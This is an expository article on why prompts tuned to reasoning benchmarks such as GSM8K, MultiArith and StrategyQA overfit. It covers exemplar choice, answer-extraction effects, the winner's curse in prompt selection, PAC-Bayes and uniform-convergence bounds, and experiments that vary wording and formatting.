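# Prompts tailored to reasoning benchmarks: why they overfit and how well they transfer

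## How a prompt comes to be fitted to a benchmark

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model along with a question. It may contain instructions, worked examples, or both. The same model can answer many more questions correctly with one prompt than with another, so researchers look for good prompts, and they usually judge them by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. But a prompt may score well because it suits that benchmark's style of question, the required answer format, the program that marks the answers, or the quirks of the one model on which the researcher tried it. Such a gain shrinks or disappears when someone uses the prompt on a different benchmark or with a different model.

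### Prompts and exemplars

A *few-shot* prompt contains a few solved questions, called *exemplars*, for the model to imitate. A *zero-shot* prompt contains none and relies on an instruction or a bare template. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses "few-shot" and "zero-shot" in this way.

In standard few-shot prompting, each exemplar gives a question and only its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the working between the question and the answer. In its first illustration, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The exemplar includes the steps, which are that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is 11, before ending with "The answer is 11." A model that continues the pattern writes out its own steps before answering a new question.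 This is called *chain-of-thought prompting*, and its effect in 2022 was large. With eight such exemplars and no further training, PaLM 540B, a Google model of the time, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on a set of school arithmetic problems.

An instruction can also get a model to write out its reasoning steps. Kojima and colleagues used the sentence "Let's think step by step" on every kind of task they tried. This makes it a *task-agnostic* prompt, one that is used unchanged for many tasks. The opposite is a *hand-tailored* prompt, which a person wrote or adjusted for one dataset.

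The original chain-of-thought prompts were partly fitted to their benchmarks. Wei and colleagues wrote the reasoning in their exemplars by hand for each task, but they used the same eight exemplars for every arithmetic dataset except the multiple-choice one, and they say those eight "did not undergo prompt engineering". They used four separate exemplars for the multiple-choice algebra dataset, and seven and six for the two main commonsense datasets. These look more fitted. Nearly every exemplar for the five-option commonsense questions first states what kind of answer is needed and then rules out the other options, a method that suits that dataset but doesn't help when a question has no options.

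### The datasets

Five datasets recur in the research on this subject. The question counts below are those of the files that Kojima and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Questions | Sample question | Right answer | What the scoring program compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many in all? | 72 | a number |
| MultiArith | 600 | A cafeteria orders 42 red and 7 green apples, and 9 students want one. How many are left over? | 40 | a number |
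| AQUA-RAT | 254 | Someone draws two cards from a pack of 52. What is the probability that both are kings? (five options) | C, 1/221 | an option letter |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | Where would I not want a fox? (five options, among them hen house, England and mountains) | A, hen house | an option letter |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | Did Aristotle use a laptop? | No | yes or no |

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Human writers composed its 8,500 problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The scorer checks only the final number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite that includes the clips question, likewise requires an exact match with the key. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right number therefore earns full marks.

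The other sets have regularities that a prompt could exploit. MultiArith comes from *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016), by Subhro Roy and Dan Roth, who took 600 problems from a website of school worksheets, 100 for each of six pairs of operations, such as addition followed by subtraction. None of the problems contains an irrelevant number, so an instruction to use every number in the question would be harmless on MultiArith but would cause errors on any dataset whose problems include a irrelevant detail such as a price or an age.

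*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced AQUA-RAT, which started from questions in the style of graduate admission tests. A solver can answer some of them by trying each option in turn. In *CommonsenseQA* (2018), Talmor, Herzig and colleagues asked paid workers to write questions around related concepts from a knowledge base, so that several of the wrong options would be closely related to the right one. Ten of those workers wrote more than 85% of the questions, so a prompt that does well on them may be fitted to those workers' habits.

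StrategyQA questions don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them. To answer the title question of *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), one has to think of comparing dates, which nothing in the wording suggests. Geva and colleagues steered their question writers towards an even balance of yes and no answers, so blind guessing gets about half right. People score 87% on StrategyQA and 88.9% on CommonsenseQA.

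### How a researcher tailors a prompt

A researcher who wants a good prompt for GSM8K writes exemplars, runs the model, reads the errors, rewords the prompt, and repeats the process, keeping the version that scores best. Each round can fit some part of the prompt to the benchmark.

The exemplars set a style of question and solution. If they come from the dataset's training questions, they share its typical question length, topics and number of steps. The writer's style also affects the score. For the chain-of-thought paper, three co-authors independently wrote out reasoning for the same eight arithmetic questions, and Google's LaMDA 137B scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with the three versions. All three beat the 6.5% it reached without written reasoning, so the method did not depend on one person's phrasing. But anyone who tried all three and published only the best would have reported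 a score 3.3 points higher than the worst version's, just from the choice of writer.

The researcher then runs the model with a limit on the length of its output. Kojima and colleagues allowed most of their models 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A prompt that brings out long, careful solutions will score lower under such a limit because the text stops before the answer, and a researcher who watches only the score will drift towards terse exemplars whether or not they improve the arithmetic. A higher limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *GEMS* (2026) allows 8,000 tokens on GSM8K problems and still needs a category for answers that were cut off, alongside real calculation errors and right answers that the scoring script missed, all of which an accuracy figure counts as wrong.

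The scoring script's misses come from *answer extraction*, the rule it uses to pick the final answer out of the model's text. Kojima and colleagues took the first number, the first capital letter or the first "yes" or "no" that followed a closing phrase. For few-shot prompts, they took whatever came after "The answer is", which is also how the exemplars end. The exemplars therefore serve partly to make the model finish in a form the script can read.

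The wording of the closing phrase can change which prompt appears better. In their StrategyQA runs, the plain zero-shot prompt scored 12.7% when the closing phrase was "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when it was "The answer is". A score of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, which almost certainly means that the program found no usable answer in most of the outputs. The step-by-step prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the corresponding phrases. Anyone who had run only the first pair would have reported a gain of 42 points from reasoning step by step, whereas the second pair shows a loss of two points.

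The problem persists with newer models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered GSM8K once and three extraction rules scored the same text. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87%, and a loose search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. A researcher using the loose rule could therefore gain up to 35 points by rewording the prompt until the answers came out in the expected format, without making the model any better at arithmetic.

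The choice of extraction rule can also reverse a comparison. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a modified model with its base version on GSM8K, using two rules from the same standard software package. The modified model scores 5.53 points lower than the base under one rule and 5.31 points higher under the other. It adds a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the rule that takes the last number takes 95 as the answer. The base model often leaves out the marker that the strict rule requires, or puts a dollar sign after it, and the strict rule then rejects the answer. Two prompts that differed only in how they made the answer end could produce the same reversal. Extraction failures also vary widely between models, so a prompt fitted to the answer format is often fitted to a particular model too. In the tables of *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction rule fails on 97.6% of one 1.7-billion-parameter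 model's answers to a multiple-choice science test, and on 0.0% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

Next the researcher reads the errors and rewords the prompt, and this step is where special cases enter. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two example instructions for an object-counting task. One is to list the items one by one before counting, and the other is to treat tomatoes as vegetables, not fruit. Either might fix the error that prompted it, but only the first helps when the list has no tomatoes. Still, rewording can matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues wanted a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items; two co-authors failed despite their best efforts, and a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A *prompt optimizer*, a program that proposes, scores and revises prompts automatically, runs the same loop without a person.

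The last step is choosing the best version of the prompt. The highest of twenty scores is likely to be partly luck, especially on a small dataset such as AQUA-RAT, where one question is worth 0.4 points. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the score on *held-out questions*, which come from the same dataset but played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. Some datasets have no separate set of questions for this. Wei and colleagues note that most of their arithmetic datasets came with only an evaluation set, so a researcher who compares versions on one of them is using the same questions that produce the final score, unless they split the set first. For two other tasks with this problem, the team used the first ten questions as exemplars and reported results on the rest. This keeps the exemplars out of the score, but the score could still be partly luck if a researcher tried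 several wordings on the remaining questions and kept the best one.

Researchers usually fit a prompt to a benchmark using only one model. The same seven CommonsenseQA exemplars raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 78.1% to 79.9% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 79.5% to 73.5%.

### Three kinds of overfitting

Overfitting means matching the particular examples at hand at the expense of others. Prompts can overfit in three ways, and a test that detects one can miss the others. $A(M, D, p)$ denotes the accuracy of model $M$ on question set $D$ with prompt $p$.

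*Sample overfitting* means that a prompt scores better on the questions that the researcher used to choose it than on held-out questions of the same dataset:

$$A(M, D_{\text{selection}}, p) - A(M, D_{\text{held-out}}, p)$$

*Benchmark overfitting* means that the gain holds on held-out questions of the prompt's own dataset but shrinks or reverses on other datasets. With $p_0$ for a plain prompt, the gain on a dataset is $G(D) = A(M, D, p) - A(M, D, p_0)$, and the measure is

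$$G(D_{\text{home}}) - G(D_{\text{other}})$$

with the home gain taken on held-out questions.

*Model overfitting* means that the gain holds on the model on which someone tuned the prompt, the *source model*, and shrinks or reverses on another, the *target model*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, who call the phenomenon "model drifting", measure it by comparing the transferred prompt $p^*_s$ with the target's own best prompt $p^*_t$, both on the target:

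$$A(M_t, D, p^*_s) - A(M_t, D, p^*_t)$$

Overfitting makes the first two quantities positive and this one negative. The invented scores below, in per cent, show all three.

| Prompt (invented scores) | Source model, home dataset, selection questions | Source model, home dataset, held-out questions | Source model, other dataset | Target model, home dataset, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
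| Plain | 60 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Tailored on the source model | 76 | 71 | 57 | 72 |
| Tailored on the target model | – | – | – | 80 |

The researcher sees the score rise from 60 to 76. Sample overfitting accounts for 76 − 71 = 5 points of that gain. The other 11 points are a real gain on this dataset, but the same prompt gains only 2 points on the other dataset, so benchmark overfitting accounts for 11 − 2 = 9 points. On the target model, the prompt scores 72, which is 8 points below the target's own best prompt at 80 (written −8).

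Held-out questions reveal only the first of these. Fu and colleagues describe what they call prompt distributional overfitting, where a prompt can keep its score on fresh questions from the same source and still fail on harder or slightly shifted versions of the task. They define this failure by a gap between the error rate on the shifted task and the error rate on the training questions, which widens as the training error falls. Compared with a plain prompt, the gap widens by the gain on the training questions minus the gain on the shifted task. This is the same subtraction as above, except that it measures the benchmark gain on training questions and so includes any sample overfitting.

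The measures for benchmarks and models can both mislead if the *headroom* is unknown. Headroom is the difference between a model's score with a plain prompt and its best score with any prompt. The eight arithmetic exemplars of Wei and colleagues raised PaLM 540B's score by 39 points on GSM8K but not at all on SingleOp, a set of one-step problems, probably because the model already scored 94.1% on SingleOp with standard exemplars and had little left to gain. The formula would count the 39-point difference as benchmark overfitting, even though nobody had tuned the exemplars to GSM8K.

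With model overfitting, the transferred prompt's gain over a plain prompt exactly equals the target's headroom plus the (negative) shortfall. In the invented table, that is 10 − 8 = 2. If the headroom had been 5, the same shortfall would have made the target do worse than with a plain prompt. Nobody knows a model's best possible prompt, only the best one found by searching, so a cursory search on the target makes a transferred prompt look better than it is.

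## What statistical theory predicts about choosing prompts by score

Of the three kinds of overfitting, statistical theory deals only with sample overfitting. It estimates how much luck typically inflates the highest of several scores, and gives a limit that this inflation will rarely exceed.

### Selection by luck

The usual starting point is to treat a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, as Miller does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). A prompt's true accuracy $p$ is its accuracy over that whole population, and its score on $n$ questions is an estimate of $p$. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

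$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of 70% and 100 questions, this comes to 4.6 points.

Suppose a researcher scores sixteen prompts on 100 questions, and all sixteen have a true accuracy of exactly 70%. If their errors were independent, the highest score would average 1.77 standard errors above the true accuracy. The researcher would report about 78%, which is 8 points too high. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the inflation to about 2. The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts. With only four prompts, the factor is 1.03 instead of 1.77, so the highest score on 100 questions would still be almost 5 points too high.

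*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score reported after a search can answer two different questions. One is which candidate scored best on the questions it was tested on, and the other is how well the result of such a search would do, on average, on fresh questions. Most readers of a benchmark table want to know the second, but the winner's own score overestimates it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

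The figure of 8 points is too pessimistic, though, because the sixteen errors are not independent. All the prompts are tested on the same questions, usually with the same model. If the sample contains many easy questions, all sixteen scores rise together and the same prompt still wins. Miller expects scores on shared questions to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, and the correlation should be stronger for sixteen wordings of one instruction.

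Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, handle this by splitting each prompt's error into a part that all the candidates share and a part specific to that prompt. The shared part averages out to zero over many possible samples of questions, so only the specific part inflates the winner. For prompts with the same true accuracy, the size of the specific part depends on how often two of them disagree, meaning that one gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. If $d$ is the share of questions on which this happens, the expected inflation for the best of sixteen is about

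$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Independent prompts with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of questions, and at that rate the inflation is again 8 points. The table shows the inflation for lower rates of disagreement.

| Questions on which two prompts disagree | Inflation on 100 questions | On 254 (the size of AQUA-RAT) | On 1,319 (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent errors) | 8.1 points | 5.1 points | 2.2 points |
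| 20% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Hu and Tang's experiments, in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, suggest that the lower three rows are the realistic ones. The variance they report implies that a rewrite changes the marks on very roughly 3% to 20% of questions.

Some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. For simplicity, assume again that errors are independent, and that the true accuracies of the sixteen prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points. On 100 questions, the winner would lead the average prompt by 9.7 points, of which 2.9 are real and 6.8 are luck. On 1,319 questions, it would lead by 5.8 points, of which 4.9 are real. Choosing by score is therefore still worthwhile on a small benchmark because it yields a better prompt, but most of the reported improvement is luck.

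People who tailor prompts by hand usually try one rewording at a time, and the same effect can then make a prompt worse. Suppose that a rewording makes a prompt 3 points worse and that the standard error of the measured difference is also 3 points. The new wording will still outscore the old one about one time in six. When it does, the measured difference is on average 4.6 points too high, so the researcher sees an average improvement of 1.6 points and adopts the worse prompt. This matters most when few rewordings help. Hu and Tang found that, after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the one they were meant to replace.

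### A limit that covers every candidate

These averages require a known number of candidates and a rough idea of how much they disagree. A *generalization bound* requires less information and gives an upper limit, with a stated probability, on a prompt's true error (the share of answers in the whole population that the scoring program would mark wrong).

The simplest one takes two steps. For a single prompt chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly good score. The probability that the true error exceeds the observed error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $N$ candidates, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the *uniform-convergence bound*. With probability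 at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The square root is the penalty for choosing among $N$ prompts. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 3.4 points for one prompt and 4.7 for sixteen. It grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of $N$. There are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and allowing all of them gives a penalty of 29 points, about six times the penalty for sixteen.

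The count includes strings that nobody would ever try because $N$ has to cover every prompt the researcher could have ended up with, and that number is hard to determine when each version depends on the results of the previous one. A count of sixteen is correct only if the researcher wrote all sixteen prompts before seeing any scores on these questions.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts the candidates a researcher could reach by using earlier scores to pick each new one. A score on $n$ questions can take $n+1$ values, so $k$ rounds could lead to about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different candidates. For sixteen rounds on GSM8K, this count raises the penalty from 5 points to about 20. Even that count is too low if the researcher also reads the model's wrong answers, which give more information than the scores. Counting every string of the permitted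 length avoids the problem, because that count includes the final prompt however the researcher arrived at it.

These are worst cases, and overfitting to reused benchmarks has been much milder in practice. Image classifiers showed little or no overfitting to two famous test sets after almost ten years of reuse. Mania and colleagues attribute this to the same agreement between candidates that shrinks the winner's curse. Across 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

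The uniform-convergence bound is weak for reasoning benchmarks because their prompts are long. The penalty grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and on 1,319 questions it reaches 100 percentage points at about 240 tokens. A bound above 100% error is called *vacuous* because it is true of any prompt. Chain-of-thought prompts with eight worked examples are typically longer than 240 tokens, so the bound is vacuous for them.

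### A language model as the prior

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, argue that prompts overfit much less than this counting suggests. Almost all of the $10^{94}$ strings are gibberish, and the prompts people write come from the small, predictable part that reads like language. A bound can use this by assigning a smaller penalty to a more predictable prompt.

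The uniform-convergence bound divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the candidates. An unequal division works just as well, as long as the shares add up to no more than $\delta$. Let $P(\theta)$ be a probability distribution over prompts, called the *prior*, which the analyst must fix without looking at the questions. Give each prompt $\theta$ the share $\delta P(\theta)$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $\varepsilon$ as before gives a penalty of

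$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(\theta)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The penalty is now smaller for prompts that are more likely under the prior. If all $N$ candidates are equally likely, then $P(\theta) = 1/N$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Akinwande and colleagues use a more general version, a *PAC-Bayes bound* that David McAllester proved in 1999. It covers someone who picks a prompt at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the scores. The penalty then contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ is from the prior:

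$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel P) = \sum_\theta Q(\theta)\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}$$

Choosing a single prompt $\hat\theta$ puts all of $Q$ on it, so the sum reduces to one term, $\ln\frac{1}{P(\hat\theta)}$, the same quantity as above.

It remains to choose $P$, and this is where the language model comes in. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole prompt is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that $\ln\frac{1}{P(\hat\theta)}$ is the prompt's negative log-likelihood under the language model. For a prompt with tokens $\hat\theta_1, \dots, \hat\theta_L$, the bound becomes

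$$\text{true error} \le \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat\theta_j \mid \hat\theta_{<j}) + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 2}{2n-1}}$$

If the language model assigns a 20-token prompt an average probability of one in twenty per token, the penalty on 1,319 questions is about 17 points instead of 29.

The experiments behind this argument are all on image classifiers. Akinwande and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and texts into vectors. To classify photographs with CLIP, you write a short text for each class, such as "This is a dog", and the program picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. The "prompt" is the full set of these texts. It contains no worked examples, and the model doesn't write out any reasoning or produce text that a script must search for an answer.

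Some of the prompts were existing handwritten ones. The team generated the others with a program that imitated what they call an overeager prompt engineer. It extended the text for one class at a time, trying each of CLIP's 49,408 tokens in the next position and keeping the token that gave the lowest error on the training images. The prior was LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The table gives results for the larger of the team's two CLIP models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

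| Prompts and data | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound | Uniform-convergence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 44.8% |
| Greedy search, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| Greedy search, CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% | 47.1% |
| Greedy search, CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% | 167.5% |
| Greedy search, CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | 63.7% | 180.1% |

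The ImageNet bound of 32% is about 6 points above the actual test error, which is unusually close for this field. Earlier bounds for ImageNet networks that also used data-independent priors were 93% or higher.

The last two rows fit less well with the claim that prompts hardly overfit. With 20 images per class, the search produced prompts that scored 12 and 21 points lower on new images than on the images used to choose them. The ImageNet result comes from a training set of about 1.28 million images. Tuning a prompt on a few hundred reasoning questions is closer to the small-data cases, although it means choosing one prompt rather than a separate text for each of 10 or 100 classes.

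Another experiment better supports the idea that prompts can memorize little of their training data. The team ran the same search after giving a share of the training images random labels, which a large neural network can memorize. As that share grew, the prompt search's training accuracy fell along with its test accuracy, so the search could not find words that encoded the wrong labels.

None of this requires the prompt to make sense. When the team restricted the search to English dictionary words, the text it found for the class "frog" was "froggery phthalid auhuhu rippit hideousness". Together, the texts for all ten CIFAR-10 classes had an error of only 3.3% on new images from the test set. But the words presumably suit some peculiarity of CLIP, and there is little reason to think they would work with another model.

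### Small datasets and long prompts

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied the approach to a language model and a realistic amount of data. They used a prompt optimizer with only 150 to 300 labelled online comments to find prompts for classifying hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With so little data, the prior used by Akinwande and colleagues gives weak results, because it scores a prompt by the probability a language model assigns to it with no preceding text, and most sensible instructions are quite improbable as the opening words of a text.

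The remedy was to give the language model a sentence describing the task before computing how likely the prompt is. After a sentence about finding labels for hate speech detection, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a negative log-likelihood of only 17. Its bound, which holds with 90% probability, was 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. Without the introductory sentence, the best bound the optimizer reached was 88.2%. A third run optimized for accuracy alone and ended with a long question that listed race, religion, ethnicity and so on. This prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%.

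The confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment can't establish that the shorter prompt generalized better because it was more predictable. A guarantee of at most 47% error on a yes-or-no task is also not much use to anyone deploying the prompt. The result does show that a bound of this type can be non-vacuous for a real language model with a few hundred examples, as long as the prompt is short and the task is easy to describe. Worked examples with several lines of arithmetic each would have a far higher negative log-likelihood than a four-word question.

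Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, ask how many questions one needs for a prompt of a given length. They count a prompt as successful on a question if the model then assigns the correct answer a probability above some threshold. Their theorem states that, for $N$ questions, a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and all prompts of up to $L$ tokens, the success rate on the sample differs from the success rate in the population by at most

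$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. To keep the difference below a fixed size, $N$ must therefore grow in proportion to $L$. The uniform-convergence bound already implies this, and with better constants. To guarantee a 20-token prompt to within 5 points, the new formula needs about 730,000 questions and the older one about 44,000.

A theorem in the other direction shows that if the prompt is long compared with the number of questions, there are models and question populations for which some prompt does almost perfectly on the sample and fails almost everywhere else. The proof constructs such a model by taking a large pool of questions and assigning a different prompt to every possible sample of $N$ questions from it. Given one of these prompts, the model answers every question in the corresponding sample correctly and all other questions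 incorrectly. The answers are stored in the model, and the prompt only identifies the sample. With 1,319 questions and a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of about 525 tokens is long enough to identify a sample in this way and still fail on at least 90% of the population. Few-shot prompts for reasoning tasks can easily be that long.

No real model is built like this, and the theorem doesn't imply that a researcher would find the worst-case prompt. CLIP's behaviour on random labels suggests that actual models are far from this worst case. But the theorem does rule out a better guarantee based on prompt length alone. A stronger guarantee for a 500-token prompt has to assume something about the model or about which prompts people choose, as the PAC-Bayes approach does.

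### What the bounds assume

All of these results hold only if the questions are drawn independently from one population. Benchmarks often violate this because their questions come in related groups. Miller recomputed the standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating each passage as a group made them three times as large, which is about the precision that a ninth as many independent questions would give. CommonsenseQA may have a similar problem if a prompt suits one writer's habits, since ten people wrote most of its questions.

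The derivations also assume that the model was fixed before anyone drew the sample, so it must not have trained on the questions used for selection. If it has already seen those questions with their answers, every prompt can score higher on them than on new ones, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the scores. Akinwande and colleagues state this assumption and say they can't check it for CLIP, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The same doubt applies to any model trained on web text and tested on a popular public benchmark.

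Finally, the bounds hold only if the new questions come from the same population as the old ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives bounds of the same family for fine-tuned safety classifiers, and notes that they must be recalculated after any change in deployment that alters this population. Bounds of this kind therefore limit sample overfitting but not benchmark or model overfitting.

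The instruction to use every number in the question would be harmless on MultiArith. It is short and natural, so its penalty is low compared with that of other prompts, and a gain from it on some MultiArith problems should carry over to others of the same type. But testing it on more MultiArith questions, however many, would not reveal the errors it causes on problems with irrelevant numbers, or whether a different model would benefit from it, since every score in the calculation comes from the original model.

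## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

The simplest way to measure how much wording matters is to keep the model and the questions fixed and change only the prompt. Between 2021 and 2024, such experiments reported differences of 2 to 76 points. Many of the largest differences came from classification tasks and from scoring methods that researchers have since criticized, so they don't reliably predict how much rewording would change a newer model's score on a reasoning benchmark.

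### Trigger sentences

Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen ways to begin a model's answers to the 600 questions in MultiArith. They supplied the opening sentence, and the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 2022, continued from it. The table shows the scores for eleven of the sixteen openings and the score without one.

| Opening of the answer | Intended effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 78.7% |
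| First, | encourages reasoning | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | encourages reasoning | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.3% |
| Let's think | encourages reasoning | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | encourages reasoning | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleads | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleads | 18.7% |
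| (no sentence) | – | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleads | 9.3% |

All nine encouraging sentences beat the empty opening by at least 28 points, and none of the other seven beat it by more than about one. So the main thing is whether the sentence gets the model to write out its working. Even so, the nine encouraging sentences differ by up to 33 points, and leaving "step by step" off the best one costs 21. (The sentence that asks for an incorrect answer is hard to interpret, since a model that followed it perfectly would score zero.)

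This comparison used the same dataset as the paper's headline result, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7%. If the team chose the sentence by its score here, 78.7% was selected as the highest of sixteen scores and is probably a slight overestimate. The sentence beat "First," by only eight questions out of 600, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two is better. It also doesn't show that the ranking would hold on another dataset.

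This objection doesn't undermine the gain itself. Picking the luckiest of a few good sentences would add perhaps two points on 600 questions, and the gain is 61. Six different sentences scored above 70%. "Let's think step by step" also raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, which wasn't part of the sixteen-way comparison.

### Exemplars in chain-of-thought prompts

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompts were fairly robust on arithmetic. When Kojima and colleagues split the eight standard exemplars into two groups of four, the groups scored 89.2% and 90.5% on MultiArith. Two exemplars gave 84.8% and all eight gave 93.0%.

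Wei and colleagues tested robustness more widely on LaMDA 137B. The three co-authors each wrote out the reasoning for the same exemplars, and the first writer added a deliberately terse version. The tests also included three random sets of eight exemplars from GSM8K's training questions, with the solutions that paid workers had written for that dataset. SVAMP and MAWPS in the table below are two other collections of arithmetic word problems. In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads up.

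| Exemplars (LaMDA 137B) | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| First writer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% | 99.6% |
| Second writer | 15.5% | 35.2% | 58.2% | 77.5% |
| Third writer | 17.6% | 37.5% | 60.1% | 71.4% |
| First writer, terse style | 11.1% | 38.7% | 59.6% | – |
| Three random sets from GSM8K | 12.6–12.7% | 32.8–35.6% | 53.9–60.9% | – |

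Every version with reasoning beat the answers-only exemplars on all three arithmetic datasets. The sets drawn from GSM8K did slightly worse on GSM8K than the first writer's general-purpose exemplars, which is evidence that the gain did not come from matching the benchmark's style. The gain also generally held when the number of exemplars changed, and the order of the exemplars made little difference on arithmetic.

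The choice of version still matters to anyone who picks one by its score. The terse style scored lowest of the reasoning versions on GSM8K and highest on SVAMP, so a researcher who tested only one of these datasets would reach a conclusion about terseness that the other contradicts. Results also varied by dataset when the team replaced the written reasoning with a bare equation. This scored 45.9% on ASDiv, another set of word problems, almost matching the full reasoning at 46.6%, but only 5.4% on GSM8K, no better than giving no reasoning.

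On the coin-flip task, the model scored almost perfectly with the first writer's exemplars but gained less than half as much with the third writer's. Shuffling the exemplars produced scores with a standard deviation of 8 points for the second writer and 11 for the third. Wei and colleagues suggest that several exemplars in a row with the same answer bias the model towards that answer, and they conclude that prompt engineering "still does matter".

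### Formatting, exemplar order and misleading instructions

Three other well-known experiments from this period used classification tasks, in which the model picks one of a few labels and writes no reasoning.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, meaning the colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and numbering around the text. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten plausible formats and measured the *spread*, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. They mainly tested versions of two open models, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. On one task with four labels, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when the team removed the colons after "passage" and "answer". Larger models, more exemplars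 and instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) did not remove the effect.

Part of the typical spread between the best and worst formats is luck. If ten formats were equally good and any two disagreed on 20% of 1,000 questions, the best would still beat the worst by about 3 points on average. Luck of that size explains less than half of the median spread and almost none of a 76-point spread.

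Sclar and colleagues also made two formatting changes in a row and checked how often accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did so in about 33% of cases, which is what random shuffling would give. Someone who adjusts a prompt's punctuation step by step and keeps each improvement is therefore not learning a general rule about which punctuation works.

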